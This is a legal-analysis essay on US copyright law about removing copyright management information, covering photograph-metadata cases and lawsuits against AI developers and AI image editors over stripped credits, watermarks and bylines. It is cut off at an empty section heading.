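American estate agents list homes in shared databases called multiple listing services, and CoreLogic sells software for running them. When an agent uploaded a photograph, the software saved a smaller copy and deleted the original. CoreLogic had built this feature with ready-made code libraries that could not read or write EXIF metadata, where a digital camera records its settings and sometimes the author and copyright owner. The smaller copy therefore lacked that metadata, although any visible watermark survived. Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel, who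 photograph houses and license the pictures to agents, sued CoreLogic in 2014.

The plaintiffs lost on nearly every point in the trial court. In the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgement* (2016), Judge Bashant found no evidence that any particular photograph still had copyright management information (CMI) when an agent uploaded it. She held that the agents, not CoreLogic, had uploaded the photographs. She also found no evidence that the loss of metadata was more than "an unintended side effect" of the software libraries.

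In *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.* (2018), the Ninth Circuit upheld the result for a narrower reason. Judge Berzon ruled that the photographers had no evidence that CoreLogic knew the removal of copyright management information would aid infringement. She did not decide whether CoreLogic had removed the information intentionally, or whether a software developer can be liable for what other people do with its product.

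The photographers argued that metadata is one way to identify a stolen picture, so removing it might let somebody use their work undetected. Berzon replied that this was "a general possibility that exists whenever CMI is removed". If it were enough, anyone who intentionally removed CMI would meet the rest of the test, and the words about infringement would have no effect. The history of the treaty supports her. The draft of August 1996 prohibited knowing removal without further conditions, and the drafters added the link to infringement after delegates asked for one. The following year Marybeth Peters, then Register of Copyrights, told a House subcommittee that the American provisions "do not apply to those who act innocently".

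Berzon required evidence that future infringement was "likely, albeit not certain", but not proof that anybody had already infringed or that the defendant was certain somebody would. The evidence could be a "pattern of conduct" that the defendant knew about, a phrase she took from a criminal case. In her opinion of June 2018, she asked whether the defendant "was aware" of the probable effect of its actions, omitting the statute's alternative of "reasonable grounds to know". Justia's *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc* (2018) records a further opinion or order that August, and the version that other courts now quote adds "or had reasonable grounds to be aware". The addition could matter a good deal to AI providers, because it is easier to prove what a company should have learned from its own records than what its managers realised.

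The photographers' own testimony weakened their case. Vandel knew of two unauthorised uses of his pictures, both of which he had learned about from the agent who commissioned the pictures. Before the suit, he had never looked at the metadata of a photograph in a listing system. Stevens had not realised that he could see the metadata of a picture from the internet by right-clicking on it. This made it difficult to argue that CoreLogic should have foreseen harm from the loss of information that the photographers themselves did not use.

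### Photographs of hotels

Victor Elias, who photographs hotels and resorts, did use his metadata, but he also lost. He said he put his name, copyright notice and contact details into the metadata of every image. He licensed the pictures to hotels in the Starwood and Wyndham chains. A company then called ICE Portal, later part of Shiji, passed the hotels' pictures on to travel sites such as Expedia. Its software converted them to JPEG files in standard sizes, which sometimes erased the metadata. Shiji processed more than 9,400 images for the two chains, including 220 by Elias. In 2016 he found unlicensed copies of his photographs, without his metadata, on unrelated websites. He sued Shiji in 2019 but did not sue the websites.

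In the Eleventh Circuit's *Victor Elias Photography, LLC v. Ice Portal, Inc.* (2022), Judge Covington adopted Berzon's reading of the statute for the federal courts of Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Elias relied mainly on a 2016 arbitration in which a competitor, Leonardo, had accused Shiji of copying images from Leonardo's database and removing the CMI. He argued that Shiji had known since then what its software did. Covington called this "a tempting inference" but rejected it. At most, she held, Shiji learned from the arbitration that its software erased some metadata, in different fields from those Elias used, but not that infringement was likely to follow.

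Covington was more specific than Berzon about what evidence would have helped to prove knowledge. She noted that no evidence showed Shiji had learned that copyright owners "routinely rely on embedded CMI to police infringements", or that infringers preferred pictures from travel sites because they had already lost their metadata. She also declined to hold that an earlier suit or arbitration can never give a defendant the necessary knowledge. She gave a weaker reason too, that Shiji need not have known that it was "engaging in conduct that violated the law". That is true, but the test under section 1202(b) is what the defendant knew about infringement, not what it knew about section 1202.

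Elias showed that he searched Google for his own name, which sometimes finds pages with that name in an image's metadata, but there was no evidence that Shiji knew photographers did this. He also could not connect Shiji to the unlicensed copies. The hotels displayed the same pictures on their own sites with the metadata intact, and anyone could have taken a screenshot, which does not preserve metadata. Elias admitted that he did not know where the infringers had found the pictures.

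The Supreme Court declined to hear Elias's appeal in January 2023. JURIST's *US Supreme Court declines to review dismissal of copyright metadata removal lawsuit* (2023) describes the ruling as requiring evidence of "specific instances of infringement". Elias had read it that way too, and Covington answered, "Not so". She examined particular infringements only because Elias argued that Shiji's conduct had caused them. A plaintiff can instead prove that infringement was likely and that the defendant had reason to know it.

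Evidence that Shiji's staff had discussed complaints about pirates harvesting clean pictures from Expedia would have helped to meet the test. So would evidence that the stolen copies had file names that only Shiji's software produced. A letter from a photographers' association explaining how its members search for metadata would have helped on concealment, if somebody at Shiji had read it.

Berzon and Covington also reasoned that an infringer can strip metadata without help, so its earlier loss makes little difference. This is convincing for hidden fields that disappear in a screenshot, but less so for a name across the middle of a wedding photograph, since the customer in that example uses an AI editor because she cannot paint the missing lawn herself. The statutory test is whether the removal will "enable" or "facilitate" an infringement, and a provider's argument that many other editors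 would have done the same job does not show that its own editor gave no help.

### Inferring knowledge from an unexplained picture

Two years before *Stevens*, Berzon wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Friedman v. Live Nation Merch., Inc* (2016), which favoured a photographer. Glen Friedman photographed the hip-hop group Run-DMC in the 1980s and later licensed some of the pictures to Sony Music for a website where fans could download them. According to the opinion, the pictures on that site came with information identifying Friedman as the copyright owner. Live Nation, a music merchandise company, used his photographs on T-shirts and a calendar without asking him. It admitted infringement but denied violating section 1202, and the trial judge agreed because Friedman had no evidence that Live Nation had removed any copyright information.

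The appeals court revived the claim, holding that Friedman could win by proving that Live Nation distributed his pictures knowing that somebody had removed the CMI, even if Live Nation had not removed it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Friedman v. Live Nation Merchandise, Inc* (2016), the pictures on the merchandise were strikingly similar to those in Friedman's book and on Sony's website, and the only material difference was the missing CMI. A jury could therefore infer that Live Nation knew. Courthouse News reported that Live Nation had never said how it got the photographs. The judges considered that information "particularly within" the company's knowledge, as quoted in Justia's *Friedman v. Live Nation Merchandise* (2016), and thought it unfair to demand more detailed proof from Friedman before trial.

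The ruling left the question of Live Nation's liability to a jury. The inference also depends on a person having chosen the pictures, as Live Nation's staff did when they compiled a guide to available images of the group. If software processes a million uploads, an unmarked output that matches a marked original does not suggest that any employee compared the two. *Friedman* is therefore more useful against a magazine that prints the wedding picture than against the company whose editing software removed the mark.

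### Hiding one's own infringement

In *Mango*, the defendant concealed its own infringement. Gregory Mango, a freelance photographer, photographed a man at the centre of a discrimination case against New York City. The *New York Post* licensed the picture and printed Mango's name underneath. Three months later Michael Hayes, a journalist at BuzzFeed, downloaded the picture from the *Post*'s website and published it without a licence. He credited the man's law firm instead of Mango.

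BuzzFeed relied on *Stevens* to argue that it had no reason to expect *future* infringement by somebody else. The Second Circuit rejected this. The statute refers to "an infringement" without specifying whose or when, and "will" modifies the verbs "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal". A defendant therefore needs to know only that the missing or altered credit will help to hide an infringement, which may be the defendant's own and may already have happened. Hayes had written more than a thousand articles for BuzzFeed and knew he needed permission to use photographs. The trial judge found that he should have realised that crediting the law firm would suggest BuzzFeed had that permission.

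Park distinguished *Stevens* because the photographers there had not alleged any infringement by CoreLogic. That is correct, but it was partly due to how they framed their case. CoreLogic also ran a service for mortgage lenders, and at least 25 of the two men's photographs appeared in its products without their permission, according to the Southern District of California. They never sued for infringement over that use. Even if they had, they would have needed to explain how the missing metadata helped CoreLogic hide the infringement, whereas the false credit in *Mango* had an obvious effect on readers.

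The wedding customer who posts the clean picture is in much the same position as BuzzFeed. She has no licence, she knows the photographer's name was there, and its absence makes the picture look paid for. The photographer can rely less on *Mango* against the provider. Even if the provider infringed copyright by making the clean copy, it returned that copy to the customer, who had already seen the name, so the removal hid nothing from her. The photographer has a better argument that the provider had reason to know about the *customer's* infringement. There must also be some infringement to hide or assist. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about training data, the Northern District of California (2025) took the view that a defendant whose copying is fair use cannot have the required intent.

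Bersh argues that courts apply the intent requirement so lightly that it hardly limits section 1202. *Mango* partly supports her, because it makes the requirement easy to meet when the defendant is also an infringer. But CoreLogic and Shiji both won without a trial because the photographers could not prove that the companies had the required knowledge. Those companies' automated software is also more like an AI editor than the journalist in *Mango* was.

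### A general-purpose editor

*Stevens* and *Victor Elias* give the provider a strong defence when an editing tool drops the wedding preview's metadata while brightening the sky. Image software commonly lost metadata when those disputes arose. The Ninth Circuit cited 2015 tests by the Embedded Metadata Group in which seven of fifteen social media sites, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, failed to preserve EXIF data. The photographer would need evidence that the provider had reason to connect the lost metadata with infringement, and the photographers in both appeals failed to find any.

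It is less certain whether the provider removed the metadata "intentionally." Bashant would have said no, but neither appeals court decided the point. An engineer who reads a bug report about lost copyright fields and leaves the code unchanged knows that every later upload will lose them too. In much of American civil law, people intend a result if they know it is substantially certain to follow from their actions. A court could apply that rule to section 1202(b)(1), or it could decide that Congress used "intentionally" to mean a purpose of removing CMI. Judges have reason to be wary of the first reading because it would cover a lot of ordinary software, although the infringement requirement would still protect most developers.

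The provider has a weaker defence if the editor removes the lettering at the customer's request, because the removal is then clearly not a side effect. Berzon cited a legal handbook that advises photographers to put their names on the face of the image, partly because painting over a watermark looks more deliberate than losing metadata. The provider would answer that the customer made the deliberate choice. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes a similar argument that Perplexity made to the Ninth Circuit in a dispute with Amazon over access to computers. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the user who instructed its AI shopping assistant.

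The photographer might reply that the provider's intent lies in the design, since its engineers trained the model to erase whatever a user points to. The trial judge doubted a similar theory in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic. Bersh quotes the judge's March 2025 remark that the publishers' own allegations "arguably undermine" the claim that Anthropic removes CMI by design, because some of Claude's answers did credit the songwriters. By that reasoning, it is hard to say that an editor is designed to remove photographers' names if it keeps them unless a user asks otherwise. But the editor is designed to follow users' instructions, and a court would have to decide whether that general purpose makes each removal intentional.

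The provider of a general editor can also point to many innocent requests, such as a photographer replacing her own old logo, a family cleaning up pictures it has paid for, or someone deleting a camera's date stamp. Under *Stevens*, the mere possibility that some other customer is infringing would not be enough. But a watermark on an unpaid preview gives the provider more specific information than a metadata field does, because its main purpose is to stop people from using the picture before they pay. If the provider's records showed that people often asked it to remove watermarks from stock agencies' previews, a photographer who sued could plausibly argue that infringement was likely and that the provider had reasonable grounds to know it. Without such records, the outcome is hard to predict.

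### A product sold as a watermark remover

A company that advertises a "watermark remover" can hardly deny that it intends to remove watermarks. It might still argue that it does not intend to remove CMI, because some watermarks contain none. A video app's logo, for example, may not identify who made or owns the clip. The statute does not specify whether a defendant must know that a mark fits the legal definition. Since Congress allowed for violators who do not know they are breaking the law, it would be strange to require them to know the definition in section 1202(c). Knowing that the mark gives a photographer's name should be enough.

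On infringement, the seller has a more serious defence. It would say that the product is for people's own pictures, and it would probably put this in its terms of use. But an advertisement in which a stock agency's preview turns into a clean picture shows customers how to avoid paying, and it is good evidence that the seller expects them to do so. Customer reviews that praise the savings on licence fees, and replies from the seller's support staff, would be similar evidence. This is close to the "pattern of conduct" that Berzon described, and the plaintiff would not have to trace any individual picture to an infringer. If the advertisements show only old family photographs and the seller has no complaints on file, the plaintiff's case is much weaker, whatever the product is called.

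### After a photographer complains

A notice can change what a provider knows, but both appeals courts looked closely at what the defendant had learned from earlier complaints. CoreLogic had received only one takedown notice from a property photographer while running its listing software. It promptly removed the pictures, and nothing suggested that the complaint concerned metadata. Shiji learned more from the Leonardo arbitration but still won, because Leonardo had accused it of copying a rival's database, not of helping third parties infringe through its routine processing.

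The wedding photographer's letter would be more useful if she attached the marked preview and the clean version, stated that she never allowed anyone to remove her name, and showed where the customer published the result. If the provider hosts the clean version in a public gallery and leaves it there after reading the letter, it knows that somebody removed the CMI without authority, provided that it has no reason to doubt her. It also has good reason to know that sharing the picture facilitates infringement. The remaining dispute would be over whether the provider distributed the picture, since (b)(3) does not mention public display.

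Her letter is much weaker evidence about the next upload. It does not show that another photographer's customers have not paid. It might not even show that a second request to clean *her* preview is infringing, because that customer may have bought the rights. But if the provider receives many similar letters, and most describe unpaid previews, it can no longer treat infringement as a mere possibility, perhaps even for photographers who have never written to it.

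A notice may matter more under section 1202(b) than in a suit over a user's infringement. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that in *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hold service providers liable for their users' infringement without evidence of intent. Section 1202(b) requires only reasonable grounds to know about the infringement if the provider itself intentionally removed the CMI or distributed the work knowing that somebody had removed it.

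A provider's response to a complaint is also evidence. CoreLogic rewrote its software within a few months of being sued to keep EXIF data, although the photographers said that it still lost the separate IPTC fields. A provider that makes a similar repair can argue that the earlier loss was accidental. That argument is harder for a provider that leaves the fault alone for years, but *Victor Elias* shows that awareness of the fault does not by itself prove awareness of infringement.

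### When the model recognises the mark

The software in *Stevens* did not "detect, recognize, or remove" visible marks, but some AI models can read the lettering on a picture and describe it. Suppose an AI editor's internal log for the wedding preview records that the image has a photographer's name on it and that the user wants it removed. If the model then does so and no employee ever reads the log, does the company know that its tool removed the name?

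None of the four appeals answers this question. CoreLogic's and Shiji's software recognised nothing, while *Friedman* and *Mango* concerned what people at a company knew. In *Mango* the court attributed Hayes's knowledge to BuzzFeed, in line with the usual rule that a company knows what its employees learn in the course of their work, but a model is not an employee. The photographer would argue that a human retoucher's knowledge would certainly have counted, and that a company should not be able to know less by giving the retoucher's work to a program. The provider would argue that it merely holds the information in an unread log, and that a company does not know everything on its servers.

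The answer may depend on which part of section 1202(b) the photographer relies on. The provider has the better argument against a claim under (b)(3), which requires actual knowledge that somebody removed the CMI without authority. The log may show that a name was there, but not whether the customer had permission. The log is more damaging under (b)(1), which covers removal, because it rules out the explanation that the software dropped the name by accident. If engineers trained the model to find such marks and paint over them, their intentions are also evidence against the company.

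The photographer could also use the log to show that the provider had reasonable grounds to know about infringement, because this standard covers facts that the provider could have discovered. But the provider can learn little about what the customer will do with the picture from a record that says only "photographer's watermark". A request in which the customer mentions not wanting to pay is much stronger evidence. So is an internal report on how many uploads carry stock agency marks, especially if a manager has read it. A refusal that mentions the watermark would also show that the system had recognised it.

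A provider that switches off detection to avoid creating logs may still be found to have knowledge, because American courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court did so where a defendant believed that a fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That rule would cover a company that disabled its detector after its lawyers warned it about the logs, but probably not one that never built a detector. This is awkward for judges who want companies to look for photographers' marks, because a company that looks creates evidence against itself.

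*Friedman* may help photographers obtain that evidence. A photographer cannot know what an editor recorded about her picture, just as Friedman could not know how Live Nation acquired his. If the provider will not explain what its system detected, a court could follow Berzon's reasoning and let a jury draw its own conclusion.

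## Is it unlawful to strip credits from training data?

To train a model, its developer collects copies of existing works, many of which have names and notices attached. Engineers then convert web pages, books and song lyrics into plain text, which removes much of the CMI. Under the input theory, this removal is unlawful regardless of what the model later produces.

The Ninth Circuit did not decide in *Doe v. GitHub* whether stripping credits from training data is unlawful, because the programmers had forfeited that argument. CCIA's headline about the court saving AI training overstates the ruling. A news article stored with its byline on a developer's server is an existing copy of a protected work, so on that point the argument about training data is stronger than the failed claim about AI output.

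### How credits drop out of a training set

Developers collect news stories as web pages, which also contain menus, links to other stories and a footer with a copyright notice. To separate the article from the rest, they run a text extractor, a program that estimates which parts of the page belong to the article. Three extractors come up in the lawsuits. Dragnet keeps the main text and drops the rest, including footers. Newspaper can find the headline and the author's name, but it returns them separately from the text, so they are lost unless the developer saves them too. jusText keeps passages that look like full sentences and discards most short fragments.

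Developers then filter the text. Google built its training set C4 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of much of the web. Google's engineers kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, which removes most headlines and bylines. They also deleted every line containing the phrase "terms of use" to get rid of boilerplate.

Removing duplicates has a similar effect. A newspaper puts the same copyright notice under every story, and a program that deletes repeated passages may keep one copy of the notice and leave thousands of stories without it. Developers remove duplicates because repetition wastes computing time and makes models memorise text. Google researchers found in 2021 that models trained on text without duplicates repeated memorised passages about a tenth as often. Removing duplicates may therefore make verbatim copying rarer even as it strips notices, which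 is a problem for a plaintiff who has to show that the stripping helps infringement.

A book's copyright management information (CMI) is mostly on its title and copyright pages, and a short script can delete every line that contains the word "copyright". The authors who sued Meta alleged that its engineers had done this to pirated e-books. Lyrics websites often print the songwriters' names and the publisher's copyright notice above or below the lyrics, where a text extractor may remove them as clutter.

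Engineers have an innocent reason to remove copyright notices from training data. A model trained on text that repeats "All rights reserved" learns to reproduce the phrase, which few customers want. Plaintiffs argue that removing the notices hides the copying, because a model that printed publishers' notices would reveal whose works it had learned from.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Besides meeting the double knowledge requirement, a plaintiff with an input claim under section 1202(b)(1) needs evidence that the developer had a copy of the work with its CMI attached, and that the developer, not its data supplier, removed the CMI. Both are hard to prove because developers rarely publish their training data and much of it passes through third parties. For example, the research group EleutherAI ran the web pages in its training set, The Pile, through jusText before releasing them. A developer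 that downloaded The Pile may never have had the notices that jusText removed.

A developer can also argue that extraction is not removal, because the program writes part of the page into a new file and leaves the downloaded page as it was, footer included. The developer could cite *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, where a search engine had copied photographs without the text around them. The plaintiff can answer that the developer first copied the whole page and then made a second version without the author's name, like somebody who covers the name before photocopying. This answer is more convincing for a byline directly under a headline than for a notice at the foot of an entire website.

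A claim over removing CMI from training data does not require an output that resembles the plaintiff's work, though outputs can help to show that the removal aided an infringement. Some courts have required more. According to a comparison of the AI cases by the law firm Sterne Kessler, the artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI* alleged that the companies removed CMI while taking in training images, and the judge dismissed the claim in 2024 because the model's outputs were not identical to the artists' works. The judge thus applied a test for outputs to a claim about inputs. If a developer saves a painting without its signature, later generating a picture in a different style does not undo the removal. *Doe* also makes the ruling hard to defend in the Ninth Circuit, because in an input claim the copy to examine is the one used for training.

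### How much detail does a complaint need?

The Intercept, an online news outlet, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in February 2024 only over copyright management information (CMI), not for infringement. Jed Rakoff, a federal trial judge in New York, found that the first complaint lacked specifics and let the outlet amend it.

The second version described the process step by step. OpenAI had kept the training data for GPT-4 secret, so The Intercept worked from what the company had disclosed about earlier models. One of their training sets, WebText, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had approved of. OpenAI's figures showed that it included 6,484 addresses from The Intercept's site. The outlet alleged that OpenAI had extracted the text with two tools, Dragnet, which could not keep authors and titles, and Newspaper, which could. According to the outlet, OpenAI chose not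 to save them with Newspaper because it wanted the two tools' results to match. A data scientist working for the outlet also found 2,753 of its addresses in a public recreation of C4. None of the copies there had a copyright notice or terms of use, and the vast majority lacked both author and title.

This was enough for Rakoff (2025), in *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc*, to let the removal claim against OpenAI continue. He dismissed the claim that OpenAI had distributed articles stripped of their credits, and all claims against Microsoft, with no chance to amend. To connect Microsoft with the training sets, The Intercept had relied on a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that "we have the data, we have everything", which does not show who removed a byline.

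Six weeks later, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein of the same court, the Southern District of New York, allowed removal claims against OpenAI by the *Daily News*, seven other local papers, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*. He dismissed the same claim by the *New York Times*. The *Times* had alleged that it owned more than 10 million registered works with CMI, but its complaint lacked "any specific detail on how CMI was allegedly removed during the training process" (quoted by Sterne Kessler). Stein found its assertion that OpenAI removed CMI "by design" too conclusory. The Center had explained how the tools removed CMI and why OpenAI knew that they would.

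All the news organisations lost their removal claims against Microsoft. They also lost their claims that the two companies had distributed stripped copies to users or to each other. Stein dismissed these claims without prejudice, so the plaintiffs could ask to plead them again.

OpenAI probably took no more care with the *Times*'s bylines than with the *Daily News*'s. The plaintiffs described the training process in similar terms, and the outcome depended on whether their lawyers had explained the extraction step. This is normal under American pleading rules, but it means the *Times*'s loss is not evidence that OpenAI left its CMI intact. The other rulings don't establish that OpenAI removed anything either, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the factual allegations are true.

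A third judge in the same court had dismissed a similar suit by the news site Raw Story for lack of standing. In April 2025 a federal panel brought the New York and California copyright suits against OpenAI, including The Intercept's, together before Stein.

### The choice between two extractors

The music publishers who sued Anthropic went further than the newspapers, alleging that the company had compared two extractors and preferred the one that removed more CMI.

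In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), publishers alleged that Anthropic tried two tools, jusText and Newspaper, on a web page with footnotes, a copyright owner's name and a "© 2019" notice. According to the publishers, jusText kept all three and Newspaper removed them, which was considered "a significant improvement". They alleged that Anthropic's cofounders chose Newspaper for that reason and used it on data from Common Crawl and The Pile, which contained the publishers' lyrics.

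Judge Eumi Lee had dismissed an earlier version of the CMI claim in March 2025. On 6 October she allowed the new version to continue, both for removing CMI under (b)(1) and for distributing lyrics without it under (b)(3). At that stage, Anthropic did not dispute that the publishers had adequately alleged intentional removal. It argued only that they had not shown why it would have expected the removal to conceal infringement. It said the allegations about the extractors showed at most that it wanted to remove the CMI.

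Lee thought she could infer the rest. According to the complaint, some of the cofounders knew that large language models memorise "A LOT" of their training data and then repeat it. If they expected Claude to repeat lyrics, they had reason to expect it to repeat the notices printed with the lyrics, unless they removed the notices first.

A judge who must take the allegations as true can reasonably draw this inference, but the evidence could weaken it considerably. Footnotes and site notices interrupt a text, and an engineer who calls their removal an improvement may mean only that the result reads better. jusText is also designed to remove boilerplate, so Anthropic was not choosing between a program that preserves credits and one that destroys them. The test described in the complaint involved a single page. An internal message showing that someone worried about publishers' names appearing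 in Claude's answers would help the publishers far more.

Both sides have since filed motions for judgment. The October 2025 order did not find that Anthropic had removed anything unlawfully.

### Whose infringement does the removal help?

Lee and Rakoff allowed similar claims to proceed for nearly opposite reasons. Lee relied on infringement by Anthropic itself, which the missing notices would help to conceal. She distinguished *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, in which her court had dismissed book authors' CMI claims in 2024. One reason she gave was that the plaintiffs in that case had relied on infringement by ChatGPT's users. Vince Chhabria, another judge of that court, had reasoned the same way in *Kadrey v. Meta* in March 2025. He called the CMI claim a "closer call" and accepted only the theory that Meta was concealing its own infringement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria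 allows Kadrey plaintiffs to proceed against Meta* (2025).

The Intercept argued to Judge Rakoff both that OpenAI was hiding its own unauthorised downloads and that ChatGPT gave users uncredited passages from Intercept articles, which users might then republish. Keckley (2025) reported in *The Intercept's IP Claim Against OpenAI Holds Up, Judge Says* that the judge found only the allegation about these "regurgitations" plausible.

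The concealment theory has support in *Mango v. BuzzFeed*, which also concerned a defendant's own infringement. But it assumes that the model would have printed the notices if they had stayed in the data, and that readers would have learned something from them. The second assumption is doubtful for famous lyrics. If Claude prints the whole chorus of a well-known song, the words already show that it learned the song, and a publisher's name would add little. The theory suits an obscure news report better, because a reader could not otherwise guess where the text came from.

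The theory about users avoids that difficulty but requires evidence of what users do. The Intercept alleged that at least some users respect copyright or fear being sued, and would be less willing to pass on an article with a notice attached. It also pointed to OpenAI's promise to cover commercial customers sued for infringement while using the product as advertised. The promise shows that OpenAI had thought about the risk, though a company can insure against events it considers unlikely. The outlet's data scientist got ChatGPT to regurgitate parts of its articles three times, after OpenAI had adjusted it to do so less. Under *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, which does not bind New York courts, three partial examples that an expert went looking for might well be too few to show that ordinary users were likely to infringe.

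### If training is fair use

The choice between these theories became much more important in June 2025, when Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) in the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. On 25 June, he held that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. Two days later, he rejected the CMI claim in three pages.

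His main argument is that the removal could not have concealed an infringement, because Meta's copying was fair use. Section 1202(b)(1) requires a link between the removal and "an infringement", and section 107 of the Copyright Act provides that a fair use "is not an infringement of copyright".

Chhabria added two reasons that do not depend on the wording. He did not believe that Congress would protect people who make fair use of a work but hold them liable because they "removed some boilerplate in doing so". He also pointed out that wilfully removing CMI can be a crime if it is done for commercial purposes and with actual knowledge that it will further infringement. The crime has the same infringement requirement, and he found it inconceivable that someone could commit it by assisting a lawful use.

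The authors relied on a 2015 ruling in *Murphy*, the dispute over the photograph of two radio hosts. After the Third Circuit sent that case back, the New Jersey trial court held that removing CMI in the course of a fair use can still violate section 1202(b). Chhabria disagreed with each of the court's reasons.

The New Jersey court had noted that the statute does not require an infringement to follow. Chhabria accepted this, but he distinguished an infringement that never happens from a use that would be lawful if it did happen. Removing a watermark to help someone pirate a picture can break the law even if the piracy never takes place, but removing it for a critic who is entitled to reproduce the picture does not help anyone do something unlawful.

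The New Jersey court had also reasoned that "enabling" is passive help, which would not fit well with a strict requirement of infringement. Chhabria answered that people can actively enable infringement, for instance by disabling software that prevents copying. The court's last reason was that a person can intend to assist an infringement that never occurs. Chhabria replied that in the Ninth Circuit, someone who reasonably believes a use is fair does not infringe wilfully, so a use that is actually fair should also rule out the intent to assist infringement.

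### How far the fair use argument reaches

Judge Chhabria's argument from the text is hard to fault. The plaintiff has to connect the removal to an infringement, and under section 107 fair use is not an infringement. Bersh writes that section 1202 has no fair use defence, which is true in that the section never mentions one, but Chhabria's argument does not depend on a separate defence.

A plaintiff could object that the court should look at what the developer had reason to know when it deleted the credits. In 2023 nobody could be sure that training was fair use, and a developer may even have deleted notices because its staff thought the copying was illegal. Chhabria's argument about intent does not fully cover that developer, since he qualified it with the words "at least where" the user also believed that the use was fair. His argument from the text does, because even if the developer believed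 it was concealing an infringement, it cannot have known this if there was none.

The more serious limit is that a finding of fair use covers only the copying the court examined. Chhabria had not decided whether Meta distributed the authors' books while downloading them by torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file usually upload parts of it to others. In a footnote, he explained why the CMI claim would fail even if that distribution was infringement. The authors argued that copyright notices in Llama's answers would have revealed what Llama was trained on, but they had no evidence that the notices would also have revealed that Meta shared the files with other computers.

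A plaintiff therefore has to connect the removal to the particular infringement it helped. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup, a judge of the same court, held that month that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. An author in a case like that could point to the library as an infringement, but would still have to explain how deleting copyright pages from the training text hid the library.

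If a user gets most of a news article from ChatGPT and publishes it, the user may infringe copyright even if OpenAI's training was lawful. The theory Rakoff accepted could therefore survive a ruling like *Kadrey*, but the theory Lee accepted probably could not.

### If training is not fair use

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Chhabria suggested that later plaintiffs might have a stronger argument against fair use if they had enough evidence of harm to the market for their works. A developer that defeats a CMI claim by relying on *Kadrey* could therefore lose that defence in a later case, even before the same judge.

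In 2026 the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defense from a now-defunct startup that had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to build an AI tool for legal research. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expected plaintiffs to test the ruling's reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately.

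In a court that follows the Third Circuit, a plaintiff can get past the point on which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lost, but the rest of the claim is as difficult as before. Suppose a developer trains on a publisher's novels without permission, deletes the copyright pages, and publishes a complete list of the titles it used. A court might well find infringement. But because the developer disclosed what it copied, deleting the copyright pages concealed very little, and the publisher would have to show that the deletion helped the infringement in some other way.

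The developer could also argue that it reasonably believed its training was fair use. Chhabria's comments on intent give this argument some support in the Ninth Circuit, and as long as judges disagree about whether training is fair use, it is hard to say that a developer had grounds to know it was infringing. Each ruling against fair use makes the argument weaker for data that developers prepare afterwards.

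Plaintiffs in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware may now have the most favourable law. In the Third Circuit, they can cite the broad definition of CMI in *Murphy*, the Westlaw ruling, and still the New Jersey decision that Chhabria rejected, though that decision does not bind other judges.

### The suits of 2026

Music companies brought more suits over training in 2026. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, two of the largest music publishers, sued Anthropic in August. In October a music holdings company also sued Anthropic, alleging that it had pirated songs from the internet and removed their CMI to train Claude, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*. The plaintiffs will have to support their allegations with the same kind of detail that Lee required from the first group of publishers.

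A 3D artist from Los Angeles had less success with a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of everyone in the same position, alleging that Meta had removed CMI from art it used to train AI. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reported that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit in August but allowed the artist to amend the complaint. The Intercept and the music publishers recovered from an early setback by describing particular tools. Visual artists may find this harder because their names often appear only in a file's metadata or on the web page around it. They would first have to show that the developer collected the name together with the work.

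*Kadrey* was still open in the autumn. In June 2026 the plaintiffs asked Chhabria to let them appeal his fair use ruling, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). They argued that the question was novel and that courts had already answered it differently, as Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. If the Ninth Circuit reverses his fair use ruling, his main reason for rejecting the CMI claim will no longer hold.

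Other plaintiffs may reach a jury sooner. In a suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, Chhabria moved the first trial over Meta's alleged book piracy up to 3 May 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3*, 2026). On 28 October he took over three more suits by authors against the company (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta*, 2026).

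## Who is responsible when a user asks the tool to remove a mark?

When a customer uploads a wedding preview and asks for a copy without the photographer's name, the customer chooses the picture and what to remove, but the provider's servers write the new file. Section 1202(b)(1) does not specify which of them has removed the name. The main AI suits under section 1202, against GitHub, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, concern training data or a model's own output, not a user's request to erase a mark. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, the Ninth Circuit left open whether a software developer is liable for what other people do with its product. For now, arguments about who is responsible have to draw on cases about video recorders, internet connections and web browsers.

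The provider faces direct liability for its own unlawful act if it removed the photographer's name, but at most secondary liability for the customer's act if the customer removed it. In March 2026, the Supreme Court made secondary liability for copyright infringement much harder to prove, so a photographer suing the provider will probably start by arguing that the provider removed the name.

### Who presses the button?

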